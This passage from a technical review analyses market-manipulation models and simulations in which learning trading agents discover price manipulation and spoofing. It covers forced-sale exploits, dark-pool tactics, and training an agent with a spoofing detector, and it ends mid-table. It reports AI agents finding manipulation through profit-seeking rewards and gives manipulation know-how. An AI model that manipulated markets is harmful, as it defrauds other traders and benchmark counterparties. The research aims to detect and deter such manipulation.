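Suppose a trader has to sell 100,000 shares and can trade at three equally spaced times. Suppose also that λ is $0.00001, and that 90% of an order's impact remains after one interval and 70% after two. If the trader never buys, the cheapest plan is to sell 50,000 shares at the first time and 50,000 at the last, which costs $42,500. The following plan, with prices shown relative to the starting price, costs $40,000.

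| Order | Price before | Price after | Average trading price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 100,000 | 0 | −$1.00 | −$0.50 | $50,000 |
| Buy 100,000 | −$0.90 | +$0.10 | −$0.40 | −$40,000 |
| Sell 100,000 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | −$0.30 | $30,000 |

By the third order, the first sale has lost 30% of its impact but the purchase has lost only 10%. The price is therefore above its starting level when the trader makes the final sale. Yet a trader who starts with no position cannot expect to profit by trading at these three times, because every round trip has a positive expected cost.

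This happens because impact here fades slowly at first and faster later. In the three-order example, the best middle order is a purchase exactly when G at one interval is above the average of its values at zero and two intervals, and here 90% is above 85%. If only 80% of the impact remained after one interval, the cheapest plan would be to sell 40,000, 20,000 and 40,000 shares.

Alfonsi and colleagues prove that, in general, a convex, decreasing decay, which is steepest at the start and then flattens, rules out both this behavior and profitable round trips. Schied's 2009 slides on the work give an example with a non-convex decay, the bell curve e^(−t²). No round trip is profitable in this example, and with 11 equally spaced orders the best plan trades in one direction only, but with 26 orders over the same period it alternates between large purchases and large sales.

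Exponential and power-law decay are both convex, so under the most common assumptions a selling agent has no reason to buy. Trading costs also discourage buying. In the three-order example, each share bought adds two shares to the total traded, and buying any shares is unprofitable once trading costs exceed 2.5 cents a share. But a simulator with the wrong decay curve and no trading costs would reward a selling agent for buying.

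When the depth of the order book changes over time, the shape of price impact's decay doesn't by itself determine whether manipulation is possible. Alfonsi and Infante Acevedo (2012), in *Optimal Execution and Price Manipulations in Time-Varying Limit Order Books*, find that a large market maker may create opportunities for manipulation by adding orders at existing prices or cancelling some of the best offers, but not by posting orders at better prices.

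Dark pools give a seller another reason to buy. These are trading venues that hide unfilled orders and match them at the price on a public exchange. A seller can leave a large order in the pool and buy a little on the exchange, which raises the price at which the hidden order trades. The hidden order plays the role of the N contracts. Klöck, Schied and Sun (2012), in *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool*, ask what would exclude profitable round trips whatever the exchange's price impact and however long the trader has. Three conditions must all hold:

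- Trading in the pool has to cost the trader as much in lasting price impact as trading on the exchange would.
- The temporary impact of exchange trades must not affect the pool's price.
- Each trade in the pool must carry an extra cost that grows at least with the square of its size.

Klöck and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic. Particular markets can still be safe without them, especially when the trader has little time.

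### Making other traders sell

A trader can also profit from other people's holdings if a rule forces those people to trade when prices move. Lenders demand more collateral after prices become volatile, and some funds must cut their holdings when measured risk rises. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) shows that a trader can exploit such rules even where price impact passes Huberman and Stanzl's test.

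Their simplest example has two dates and purely temporary linear impact, so each date's price depends only on that date's orders. A trader sells q shares short at the first date and buys them back at the second. The first sale moves the price, and a rule then forces other traders to sell kq shares at the second date. The trader's expected profit is

λ(k − 2)q²

With λ at $0.00001, q at 10,000 and k at 3, the trader sells at ten cents below the normal price and loses $1,000. The rule then forces sales of 30,000 shares. The trader buys back 10,000 shares at the same time, so net sales are 20,000 shares and the price is 20 cents below normal. Buying at that price gains the trader $2,000, for a total profit of $1,000. Without the forced sales, the same round trip would lose $2,000. The plan is profitable whenever the forced sales are more than twice the size of the trader's initial sale.

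The general test works out how a whole series of trades would move prices once the forced trades are included. It needs an estimate of price impact, written as a matrix A that converts orders at each date into price changes, and a matrix K that gives the forced trading caused by each order. K combines how strongly the rule's risk measure responds to prices, how strongly required holdings respond to that measure, and the delay before the rule takes effect. If the trader's orders are u, the total orders are (I + K)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix, and the expected cost is

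uᵀA(I + K)⁻¹u

The market is safe from this manipulation if the cost is zero or more for every round trip, meaning every u that adds up to zero. One can check this by symmetrising the matrix and finding its smallest eigenvalue over these round trips. If it is negative, some round trip is profitable. The test is an approximation for small trades at a point where the rule is binding, but Nicolai and Risteska prove that if a market fails it, some small round trip is profitable in the exact model.

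They apply the test to funds that aim for constant volatility by holding less of a risky asset when it has recently been volatile. When the fund rule covered one risky asset and the manipulator had 126 trading days, the market passed in every simulated state only if the funds together held less than 0.165 days of the asset's average trading volume, or $825 million for an asset that trades $5 billion a day. When the funds held a full day's volume, the market failed in 66.8% of the states. In an earlier draft, Nicolai and Risteska estimate that a profitable attack requires trading only about 1% of daily volume.

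The manipulator only needs to push the price up briefly and then back down. This raises measured volatility but leaves the price almost unchanged, so the manipulator never has to carry a large position. The tactic works best in calm markets. Suppose a fund measures volatility over 20 days and the manipulator adds a 1% rise one day and a 1% fall the next. If ordinary daily moves are 0.5%, measured volatility rises by about 18% and the fund has to cut its holding by about 15%. If ordinary moves are 2%, the fund cuts its holding by only about 1%.

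These figures come from simulated market conditions, and the model has only one strategic trader. If others also saw the forced sales coming and competed to buy the shares, the price would fall less and the manipulator would earn less.

### When hedging produces the same trades

Heavy buying just before settlement may have an innocent explanation. Suppose a dealer has promised to sell a client 100,000 shares at the closing price but doesn't own them. The dealer has to buy the shares, and buying near the close reduces the risk of paying a very different price from the one the client will pay. With the figures from the start of this section, the purchases raise the closing price by $1 but the dealer's average purchase price by only 50 cents. The dealer gains $50,000, which is what the manipulator with 100,000 contracts gained from the same trades.

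Traders call concentrated trading around a benchmark "banging the close". Saakvitne (2016) shows in *Banging the close* that it arises naturally as the best way to carry out an order.

A trader that owns N contracts and has hedged them by selling N shares short must also buy back N shares when the contracts expire, because they no longer protect it. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P 500 Options Quirk Mints Billions, Stirring Manipulation Talk* (2023) reports an untested hypothesis that this explains unusual price moves when S&P 500 options settle in the morning. Market makers may trade in the opening auction to close their hedges at the prices that determine the options' payoff. The researcher Paul Whelan told the outlet that it was "impossible to prove if it's manipulation or hedging".

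In a single-price auction, the amount a trader buys can show whether it is hedging or maximising profit. A hedger who buys all N shares in the auction pays the same price that the contracts pay out, so its price impact neither helps nor hurts it. A trader maximising profit would buy only N/2 shares in the auction, whether or not it had a hedge to close. If it did, it would buy the rest after the price had fallen back. An outsider who doesn't know N cannot make this comparison.

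Zhang suggests asking whether the trades would have maximised profit if the trader had held no contracts. This test is good at identifying someone who buys shares at inflated prices, has no hedge to close and sells them the next day. But it can also flag honest hedgers, because they too would spread out their purchases if they had no contracts to match. A dispute of this kind arose in India, where the regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of moving share prices to benefit its index options, and the firm described its trading as ordinary index arbitrage.

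Forced sales raise a similar problem. Someone who expects a fund to sell and buys from it supplies liquidity, which helps the fund get a better price. In Nicolai and Risteska's model, a trade made when nobody is being forced to trade loses money by itself, so it makes sense only as preparation for later trades. The trade may be an attempt to trigger forced sales, or an early trade by someone who expects forced trading that would have happened anyway.

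## Simulated traders that learned to move prices by trading

The plans in the models so far came from people who knew or assumed how prices would respond to each order. A learning agent isn't told how prices will respond, so it has to find a profitable manipulation from the results of its own trades. Whether it finds one depends heavily on the environment it trains in.

### Replayed prices and markets that react

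Developers usually test a trading program by backtesting, which means letting it trade against a record of past prices and calculating what it would have earned. The record is fixed, so if the program buys 10,000 shares, the next price is still the one that followed in reality, without that purchase. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, argues that a program trained this way cannot learn that its trades move prices, and so cannot learn to manipulate them.

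A developer can add an assumed cost by filling each order at a slightly worse price than the recorded one. But the simulation then returns to the recorded prices, so the assumed impact lasts for only one trade. Without permanent impact, every round trip loses money on average, and the agent learns only that trading is expensive.

Simulated traders respond to the agent's orders, which historical data cannot do. Hafsi and Vittori (2024) used a market of such traders, the ABIDES simulator, to get around the limits of historical data when training an agent to carry out large orders. Their purpose was ordinary order execution, so a developer can have good reasons to choose training in which an agent can learn to manipulate the market.

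Backtesting is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. A developer can estimate price impact from a firm's log of its own past orders and the price changes that followed, then build a simulated market that reacts to trades. A program that keeps learning while trading with real money can also learn from how the real market responds to its orders.

### A genetic algorithm among trend followers

Mizuta tested both kinds of training. The reactive market has one stock, an order book and 900 ordinary traders, who take turns placing orders for one share. Each trader forecasts the next return from the gap between the price and a fixed fundamental value of 10,000, the recent price trend, and random noise. Each trader's weight on the trend is drawn from a range up to 100, and the other two weights are drawn from ranges up to 1. This makes them strong positive-feedback traders. If the price rises from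 its fundamental value to 1% above it, a trader with typical weights expects it to rise almost another 1%.

The agent gets 800 turns. On each turn, it can buy one share at the best offer, sell one at the best bid, or do nothing. It can't place limit orders, so it can't spoof. Its strategy is a list of 800 actions fixed in advance, and it observes nothing while trading.

A genetic algorithm searches for the best list. It starts with 10,000 random lists, runs the market once with each, and keeps the 400 most profitable. It replaces most of the others with combinations of those 400, then makes random changes. After 1,500 generations it has run the market 15 million times. Each list is scored by its profit, with any shares left at the end valued at a fixed 10,000 each, so the agent can't gain by pushing up the closing price, as it could if leftover shares were valued at that price.

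In the winning list, the agent buys heavily at the start, trades little while the trend followers keep the price rising, and then sells over a long period at higher prices than it paid. The score does not refer to trends or other traders. The speculator in Ohashi's theoretical model does the same as the agent.

The result was different when Mizuta ran the same search against a fixed price record, taken from the market without the agent. With prices fixed and each leftover share valued at 10,000, buying a share earns 10,000 minus its price, whatever the agent does on its other turns. The best list therefore buys below 10,000 and sells above it. The price was mostly below 10,000, so the agent mostly bought.

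This shows that a search for profit can arrive at manipulation without being given a description of it, but it is poor evidence of how easily that happens. Every run used the same random numbers, so the ordinary traders behaved identically except where the agent's own trades changed something. This let the algorithm compare two lists without noise, but it also means the winning list fits one particular future. Mizuta ran the whole experiment once, with no test in a fresh market, and correctly argues that one case is enough to show the possibility. However, the result depended heavily on the enormous weight the ordinary traders gave to trends.

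### One institution and 20,000 herding traders

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained an agent that does observe the market. The agent is a single institution with cash equal to a quarter of the value of the freely traded shares. It trades alongside 20,000 small traders, 70% of whom follow recent returns. After a five-day rise of 10%, each of these trend followers buys with a probability of about 65%. Net demand moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, and each day the model also pulls the price about 1% of the way back towards 15 yuan.

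Each day a small neural network sets how much the institution buys and how much it sells. If the institution does both on the same day, the overlap is wash trading, meaning trading with oneself. The designers built the market so that wash trades always push the price up and leave the institution's holding unchanged. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network's 530 parameters over 800 generations, scoring each version on whole runs of 2,000 trading days.

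The trained institution repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for around 26 days, mostly wash-traded for 38, sold for 130 and then paused while the price recovered. In 20 test runs, it averaged nine cycles and a 37.7% return per run, or about 4% a year, and it made a profit in every run. Simple momentum, contrarian and threshold rules all lost money in the same market, and buying and holding lost 33%. The institution's trading profit averaged 43.8%, more than its total return, so the return doesn't come from valuing leftover shares at an inflated price.

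Zhou and colleagues then removed three features of the market one at a time, without retraining the network.

| Market | Mean return | Mean number of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 36.7% | 9 |
| Wash trades don't move the price | 39.7% | 7.7 |
| No daily price limit | 37.6% | 8.7 |
| Herding stays at full strength while the institution sells | 37.1% | 8.8 |

None of the removals reduced the return, so the finished strategy doesn't depend on any one of these features. An agent trained without them might still have learned a different strategy.

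The small traders matter little. Zhou and colleagues at one point attribute the cycles to feedback between herding and price impact, but in a simplified set of equations for the same market, the cycles continue at almost the same size when herding is removed. At the settings used, the herd's effective demand is about 1/140 of the institution's. Agents retrained with herding at between a third and twice its original strength earned average profits of 41% to 53%, with no clear trend. In Mizuta's experiment, by contrast, the agent depended on trend followers. The institution here must be exploiting mainly the price rule, though no test removed the pull towards 15 yuan.

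The title's claim about square-root impact also comes from the simplified equations, in which a smooth rule replaces the trained network. A small disturbance grows into a lasting cycle if the price response to small net orders is strong enough to outweigh two stabilising forces, the pull towards 15 yuan and the institution's tendency to return to a target holding. A square-root curve is very steep near zero, so it meets this condition once the institution has enough capital. The straight line that Zhou and colleagues substitute is too shallow, but a steeper one could meet the condition, so "necessary" is too strong a word even for the cycles. Zhou and colleagues also describe the market without an institution as always stable under linear impact in one place and unstable at moderate herding in another.

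These results don't show that square-root impact is necessary for profit. Zhou and colleagues put the threshold for lasting cycles at 1.3% to 1.6% of the free float, depending on the calculation, but an agent trained with 1% still made money. A trader with a finite horizon can profit from pushing the price once, without repeating it.

Zhou and colleagues describe the reward as the return alone, but in an appendix they compare this with training that added a bonus for completing cycles. Such a bonus would undermine the claim that the agent found the cycles by itself, but the agent still produced 6 to 11 cycles without it and made a higher trading profit (51% compared with 43%). A simpler network with no memory did about as well as the original.

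### Holdings tied to a benchmark

An agent can profit from manipulating a price without trend followers or a curved price response if it owns something whose payoff depends on that price. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman built a simulated market containing such a trader with a programmed strategy. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) let the trader learn its strategy by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network) and compared this with simple programmed strategies.

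The benchmark is calculated from trades in the market. One trader has outside holdings whose payoff depends on the benchmark, and the many background traders have none. The background traders use "zero-intelligence" strategies, bidding partly at random without forecasting or learning, so they don't chase trends and can't work out that someone is moving the benchmark.

The manipulator did worse in the market itself but more than made up for it on its outside holdings. A regulator who looked only at its trading account would see a trader losing money. The traders as a group also gained less from trading with each other, but their total gains rose once the manipulator's benchmark income was included. The extra money therefore came from outside the market, from whoever held the other side of the benchmark contracts.

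Benchmark manipulation should be among the easiest kinds for an agent to learn. If the agent has a large outside holding, each small increase in its buying immediately raises the reward, up to the optimum, so it can get there by trying small random changes. A round trip is harder to learn because the purchase is only worthwhile if the right sale follows, perhaps many steps later. The agent has to get both trades roughly right before it sees any benefit from either.

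### A learner in a noisy market

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies this harder problem, with noise as the main variable. The trader has 21 steps, starts and ends with no holdings, and may trade up to 15 units at a time. An order for v units permanently moves the price by 0.0001 × v^0.1 and executes at the previous price plus 0.0003 × v. Random news also moves the price at each step, with standard deviation σ.

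Permanent impact this concave violates the linearity condition, so profitable round trips exist, but only with small orders. An order for 0.05 units moves the price by five times what the trader pays in impact per unit, while an order for one unit moves it by a third of what the trader pays per unit.

The simplest profitable plan buys α units at each of the first n steps and sells equal amounts at each of the rest. With T steps, permanent impact θv^δ and trading cost κ, its expected profit is

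A × α^(1+δ) − B × α²

A = (nθ/2) × [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) × (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κnT/(T − n)

The first term is the gain from moving the price and the second is the cost of trading. When δ is below 1 and A is positive, the gain exceeds the cost for small enough α. The best plan here is to buy 0.18 units at each of 18 steps and sell 1.1 units at each of the last three, which earns 0.00104 on average. This is the same strategy of buying slowly and selling fast as in the √v table.

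Tsaknaki and colleagues compared five ways of finding a trading plan. Two of them, the two-speed plan above and a numerical search over all plans, used the true equations and parameters. Two others used the correct form of the equations but had to estimate the parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The fifth was a reinforcement learner called DDPG, which uses one neural network to choose trades and another to estimate the reward they will lead to. Its only inputs were the time, the price and its own holding, and it trained for 500 episodes.

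They tested each plan on 1,000 new price paths, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times for the methods that estimated parameters. The table gives the average profit in units of 0.0001. The number in brackets is the p-value or, for the methods that estimated parameters, the share of repetitions in which the result differed significantly from zero.

| Method | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
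|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search, true parameters | 23 (0.02) | 25 (0.11) | 48 (0.58) |
| Two-speed plan, true parameters | 13 (0.01) | 14 (0.07) | 32 (0.48) |
| Reinforcement learner, 500 episodes | 5 (0.001) | 5 (0.01) | 11 (0.40) |
| Model estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 (36%) | 1 (5%) | −4,082 (33%) |
| Model estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 (54%) | −2,562 (34%) | −5,942 (46%) |

No method earned a significant profit at the highest volatility, which was calibrated to real data. At intermediate volatility, the learner earned a significant profit, while the model estimated from the same number of samples lost heavily.

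Tsaknaki and colleagues overstate these results. At intermediate volatility, only the learner was significantly profitable at the usual 5% level, though they write that the two-speed plan and the model estimated from 5,000 orders were too. The two-speed plan has a p-value of 0.07, and the estimated model was significant in 5% of repetitions, about what chance alone would produce. At low volatility, the 5,000-order model beat the learner, but they credit the 500-order model with doing so.

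The learner passed the test at intermediate volatility despite earning much less on average than either plan based on the true parameters. It took much smaller positions, so its results varied less than a third as much as those of the two-speed plan.

The learner's win over the estimated model is also less impressive than it sounds. In this market an order's price differs from the previous price by exactly κ times its size, with no noise, so a trader who recorded both prices could calculate κ after one trade. The learner's reward includes this cost exactly. The rival method estimates κ from the average price of each whole order, which is noisy. At intermediate volatility with 500 orders, the standard error was as large as κ. When the estimate of κ is close to zero, the optimiser trades far too much, which probably explains the rival's heavy losses. A sensible trader with such uncertain costs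 would have traded less or not at all.

### What the reward paid for

The learner bought at each of the first 20 steps, and a rule then closed the position at the last step. Tsaknaki and colleagues present this as the discovery of manipulation, but the reward complicates that. At each step, it was

S × v − κ × v²

where S is the price and v is positive for a purchase. A purchase costs money, so the cash the trader actually receives is −S × v − κ × v². The reward credits the agent with the value of everything it buys.

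An agent that simply collected this reward at every step would buy at every step, and the closing rule would then make it sell everything at once. In a market with concave impact, many small purchases followed by one large sale happen to make money. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the reward explains why the agent buys first. When they reverse the reward's sign in an appendix, the agent learns to sell first and buy back at the end.

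Only the reversed version matches the trader's cash. This market treats purchases and sales symmetrically, so selling first is as profitable as buying first, and the mistake doesn't make the reported profits false. But it weakens the claim that the agent discovered how to exploit concave impact. Even with the correct sign, selling brings in cash immediately and buying back costs money later, so an agent that gives too little weight to the last step would produce the same pattern without learning anything about price impact.

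The reported results also suggest that the agent followed the same plan every time. The standard deviation of its profit was 0.0051, 0.0077 and 0.0434 at the three volatility levels, which is between 2.55 and 2.58 times σ in each case, as a fixed plan would produce. Buying about 0.05 units at each of 20 steps would give these figures, with an expected profit of about 0.00045. Inferring the price response from its own trades should have been much harder for the agent at the highest volatility, where the noise in one step is more than 200 times the price effect of such an order.

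The orders are close to the best size for this kind of plan, 0.07 units, but the reward as printed doesn't explain why. At a price of 1, the reward for a single step is highest for a purchase of about 1,667 units, far above the cap of 15. Something else in the training must have kept the orders small, perhaps the way the program rescales prices.

Training the same agent under linear impact would help show why it bought 20 times and sold once. With these coefficients, every round trip would then lose money, so the best plan would be not to trade. If the agent still traded the same way, the reward and the closing rule would be the cause.

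### How noise hides a profit

Volatility doesn't change the expected profit of any plan in this market, since random price moves average out to zero. It changes how long it takes to notice the profit. If a plan earns m on average with standard deviation s, its average result should reach two standard errors above zero after about (2s/m)² attempts. For the best two-speed plan, with each attempt lasting 0.39 of a trading day, as in the calibration, this gives:

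| σ | Standard deviation of profit | Attempts needed | Trading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.018 | 1,100 | 1.8 years |
| 0.003 | 0.026 | 2,600 | 4 years |
| 0.0168 | 0.148 | 80,000 | 124 years |

At the highest volatility, this plan was still profitable on average, but Tsaknaki and colleagues had little chance of detecting the profit with only 1,000 test paths. For a trader with real money, a profit that hard to detect is almost the same as none. A firm could detect it sooner by trading many stocks at once, but learning takes more attempts than detecting a profit, because the agent has to distinguish good plans from slightly worse ones, not just from plans that make nothing.

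The calibration makes manipulation harder to learn in one respect and easier in another. The volatility of 0.0168 is that of Microsoft shares over an entire order, but the simulation adds that much noise at each of the 21 steps. Spreading it over the steps would give about 0.0037 per step, not far above the intermediate level at which the learner succeeded. The impact exponent of 0.1, however, makes price impact far more concave than the exponent of roughly 0.5 found in studies of real markets. With an exponent of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the best two-speed plan earns about a nineteenth as much, and detecting its profit at intermediate volatility would take around 150,000 attempts.

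The other learners had a much easier task. Mizuta's algorithm faced no noise, because every run reused the same random numbers. Zhou and colleagues' institution earned 37.7% with a standard deviation of about 5%, so a single run was enough to tell a good strategy from an unprofitable one. These agents found manipulation in markets where its profit was easy to detect, so their success is little evidence about whether an agent could find it by trading in a real market.

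A developer with a simulator can remove the noise by reusing random numbers or running millions of trials. Success then depends on whether simulated prices respond to trades as real ones do. When the equations were right but the parameters were estimated from 500 orders, the optimised plan lost about a hundred times what the best two-speed plan would have earned, even at the lowest volatility. An agent trained in a simulator with errors like these could learn a manipulation that makes money in training, then use it in the real market, where it would lose money but still move the price.

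## Simulated traders that learned to mislead with orders and posts

Spoofing works only on traders who react to the order book, so a simulation's results depend heavily on how its designers make the other traders respond.

### A programmed spoofer among traders who read the book

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated a market in which the spoofer follows a fixed rule rather than learning. It keeps a false order to buy 200 units one tick below the best bid and moves the order whenever the best bid changes. Nobody can fill the false order, because the spoofer reacts instantly and everybody else trades one unit at a time. The researchers wanted to know whether other traders would still benefit from using the information in the order book.

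There are 28 or 65 other traders. Each has noisy private information about the asset's value and personal reasons to hold more or less of it. Some are zero-intelligence traders, who ignore the book and demand a random profit margin. Others are learners, who use recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid at price P will succeed:

chance of success = S / (S + F)

S is the number of bids at or below P that traded, plus the number of offers to sell at or below P. F is the number of bids at or above P that failed. The learner picks the price with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of success times the difference between the asset's value and the price.

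Suppose a learner values the asset at $102. For a bid of $99, S is 6 and F is 2, so the estimated chance of success is 75% and the expected gain is 75% of $3, or $2.25. For a bid of $100, S is 9 and F is 1, so the expected gain is 90% of $2, or $1.80. The learner bids $99. Now a spoofer posts a buy order for 200 units at $99 that stays unfilled. F for a $99 bid rises to 202, and the estimated chance of success drops to 3%. The learner still values the asset at $102 but now bids $100, because lower bids seem very unlikely to succeed.

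Wang and colleagues simulated many mixes of 11 trading strategies to find equilibria, in which no trader gains by switching strategies. In a market with 28 traders, small news shocks and precise private information, 88% or 98% of traders, depending on the equilibrium, were learners, which use the order book to inform their trades. The traders captured 99% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 92% when the learning strategies were removed. With a spoofer present, 78% of traders were still learners, and the traders captured 98% of the possible gains. Most traders keep using the order book even though it can mislead them, because the information is so useful, and spoofing therefore remains possible.

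Learners do worse when news shocks are large, because old orders quickly go out of date. In two of the 18 markets, Wang and colleagues found equilibria with learners only when there was no spoofer. Adding a spoofer to those two markets lowered gains from trade by about 5% to 7%. In markets where learners remained, spoofing usually lowered the gains by less than 2%.

They also ran the same market with and without the false order, keeping every trader's strategy fixed. The false order raised prices in every market that contained learners, and raised them more with 28 traders than with 65. In the smaller markets, the learners together lost an average of 184 in the simulation's units of money, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19 because some of them sold at the higher prices. The spoofer made no trades in this test, so the remaining 165 was the value of worthwhile trades that no longer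 took place.

The spoofer's own gain was small. When the spoofer could buy one unit cheaply and resell it, it earned 201.8 in the smaller markets without spoofing and 206.1 with spoofing. In later tests with 64 other traders and more units to resell, spoofing raised its profit by 9% to 21%.

### Hiding part of the book

Wang and colleagues propose that exchanges hide the best one or more price levels on each side of the book. To be visible, a false order must then sit further from the best price, and it misleads learners less there. But learners also lose honest information. The table shows the results when the spoofer could choose whether to spoof. The gains are for the other traders, with margins of error of roughly 100 to 180.

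| Market | Spoofing, full book | Spoofing, one level hidden | Gains, full book | Gains, one level hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shocks, poor private information | Always | Never | 41,793 | 41,948 |
| Medium shocks and information | Always | Never in three equilibria, 71% in one | 41,753 to 41,777 | 41,890 to 42,033 |
| Large shocks, precise information | Always | Never in one equilibrium, always in one | 41,710 | 41,192 to 41,593 |

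In the market with small shocks, the other traders would have gained about 42,225 with the full order book visible and no spoofing, so hiding one level recovered a little over a third of the loss. In the market with large shocks, hiding orders did more harm than good. With four levels hidden, nobody learned from the book and gains fell to about 39,680.

A spoofer can try to uncover the hidden levels by placing small orders at gradually higher prices. Wang and colleagues conclude that this takes more effort and risk than it is worth, but their figures are less reassuring. With one level hidden, a spoofer needed at least nine attempts per time step to beat its equilibrium profit in the market with small shocks, but only one to three in the market with medium shocks. The protection from hiding levels therefore depends on whether an exchange would notice or charge for repeated attempts.

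Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring orders at the second-best price level, where the false order usually sits. Learners who did this lost nothing measurable when nobody was spoofing. Once they could use this strategy, spoofing no longer significantly reduced the other traders' gains. A spoofer could respond by moving its order one level further back, but then it kept only about a quarter of its extra profit, even against learners who ignored no orders.

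### Liquidity and batch trading

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues added a market maker to a similar market and varied the spacing of its orders and their distance from the asset's value. The false order was again fixed at 200 units, one tick below the best bid. A reinforcement learner chose only the price of the spoofer's real sell order.

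Spoofing moved prices more and hurt learners more when liquidity was low. The best price for the spoofer's real sell order, found by trying a range of values, was 10 ticks above the asset's estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid. A spoofer therefore makes many sales at a small profit each in a liquid market, and fewer sales at a larger profit in an illiquid one. The market maker limits spoofing by placing sell orders near the asset's value. These orders show learners that low bids can succeed, and they undercut the spoofer's own sell order.

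Gu and colleagues don't report what the same seller would earn without the false order. In the 28-trader markets of Wang and colleagues, ordinary trading accounted for 98% of the spoofer's profit, so some of the higher profit that Gu and colleagues found in illiquid markets probably doesn't come from spoofing. Their finding also seems to conflict with Williams and Skrzypacz, whose model predicts the most spoofing at intermediate liquidity. But the illiquid markets in that model are full of informed traders, which makes a spoofer easier to recognise, whereas in Gu and colleagues' markets illiquidity only means that the market maker offers less.

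Updating orders faster raised a spoofer's profit more in liquid markets. A spoofer that could update its orders every 50 time steps on average earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market than one that could update about every 170, and 12.6% more in the least liquid.

Changing how the exchange matches orders had a larger effect. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, compared continuous trading with batch trading, in which the exchange collects orders for ten time steps and then matches them all at once. In one continuous market with 200 traders, a programmed spoofer gained 6,664, compared with an average of 6,049 for the others. With batch trading, it lost 20,796 while the others gained 6,739. The spoofer probably lost money because a false order can fill if it is still in the book when the exchange matches the batch, leaving the spoofer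 with units it doesn't want. When 200 traders could choose whether to spoof, 18% to 29% did so in equilibrium under continuous trading and none did under batch trading.

### Manipulation as a ready-made action

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, let the agent choose whether to manipulate, but specified in advance which actions were manipulative and what effects they would have. The agent trades two futures contracts in a rising market, and its goal is to reach a target portfolio. The market is a small grid in which each cell is a portfolio and each move is a purchase or a sale. One blocked cell represents a contract that nobody will sell at an acceptable price. The agent can buy and sell honestly, or use a separate set of spoofing actions that can move the block out of the way.

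Each change of portfolio costs 1 and reaching the target earns 1. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, calculates the best action in every cell from the full rules of the grid, so the agent never has to experiment. From one cell, spoofing reaches the target in two steps, compared with four for honest trading. Raising the cost of every spoofing action to 4.53, to represent a fine, made honest trading the best choice in every cell.

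Making spoofing unreliable worked less well. When spoofing moved the block only half the time, or one time in ten, it was still among the best actions in some cells. In several of those cells it only tied with an honest order in the same direction, because both cost the same. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues got similar results for pinging, or sending orders and cancelling them almost at once to detect hidden orders. Raising the cost of each pinging action to 4.91 eliminated pinging.

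This is weak evidence that manipulation emerges by itself. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that the model assumes the mechanism that moves the price, so the agent doesn't have to learn it. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also say they chose this grid because manipulation might not be optimal in more complex ones. The model is more useful for showing how a penalty can change the best plan, although the sizes of the penalties mean little outside the grid.

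### An agent that found the sequence itself

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave an agent ordinary trading actions and a reward for profit. The market, simulated in ABIDES, contains 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who compare the price with their own estimate of the stock's value, and ten fast traders who predict price moves from imbalance in the order book. These imbalance traders are the ones a spoofer can fool. The agent's connection to the exchange is several hundred times faster than that of the fastest imbalance trader.

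Byrd first programmed a spoofer that buys stock, posts bids just below the best bid, waits for others to raise the price, sells, and cancels its bids. Its orders and those of honest traders supplied 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, about 3% of them spoofing. A neural network trained on most of these sequences learned to score a sequence from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing), using only the type and direction of each action. On the sequences held out from training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

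The agent that replaced the programmed spoofer uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. It knows a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether the market has moved since it placed them. It can do six things:

- buy at once
- post a bid slightly below the current price
- cancel its unfilled orders
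- cancel and repost its bid
- sell everything it holds
- do nothing

The agent's reward was its profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, tested it on ten more, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

An agent that could only buy or sell immediately or do nothing earned $405 a day and had a spoofing score of nearly zero. With all six actions, the average score rose to 0.755, close to the 0.842 of a programmed spoofer using the same actions. Daily profit depended on the bid size Byrd set. It was $23,644 with bids for 750 shares, peaked at $120,997 with 1,500 and fell to $61,764 with 2,500. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to spoof without instruction. The score alone wouldn't prove this, since it ignores prices and quantities, but the agent also profited mainly at the expense of the imbalance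 traders, as a spoofer would.

The agent's success also depended on traders who reacted to imbalance and never learned from their losses. With bids for 2,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $7 million a day. The agent received less than 1% of this, and the other 1,000 traders received the rest. Real firms losing $700,000 a day each would change their strategy or stop trading, which would reduce the agent's profit.

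### Adding the recogniser to the reward

Byrd then used the neural network that recognises spoofing to discourage it during training. In one version, the reward for a profitable sale is

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

A sale that earns $1,000 after a sequence with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as $100. In another version, the recogniser scores each possible action before the agent chooses, and the agent becomes less likely to pick actions that would complete a spoofing pattern.

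The table compares the agents. The unguided learner's profit is for bids of 2,500 shares. The ten imbalance traders' losses are totals calculated from Byrd's averages per trader.

| Agent | Spoofing score | Agent's daily profit | Imbalance traders' daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
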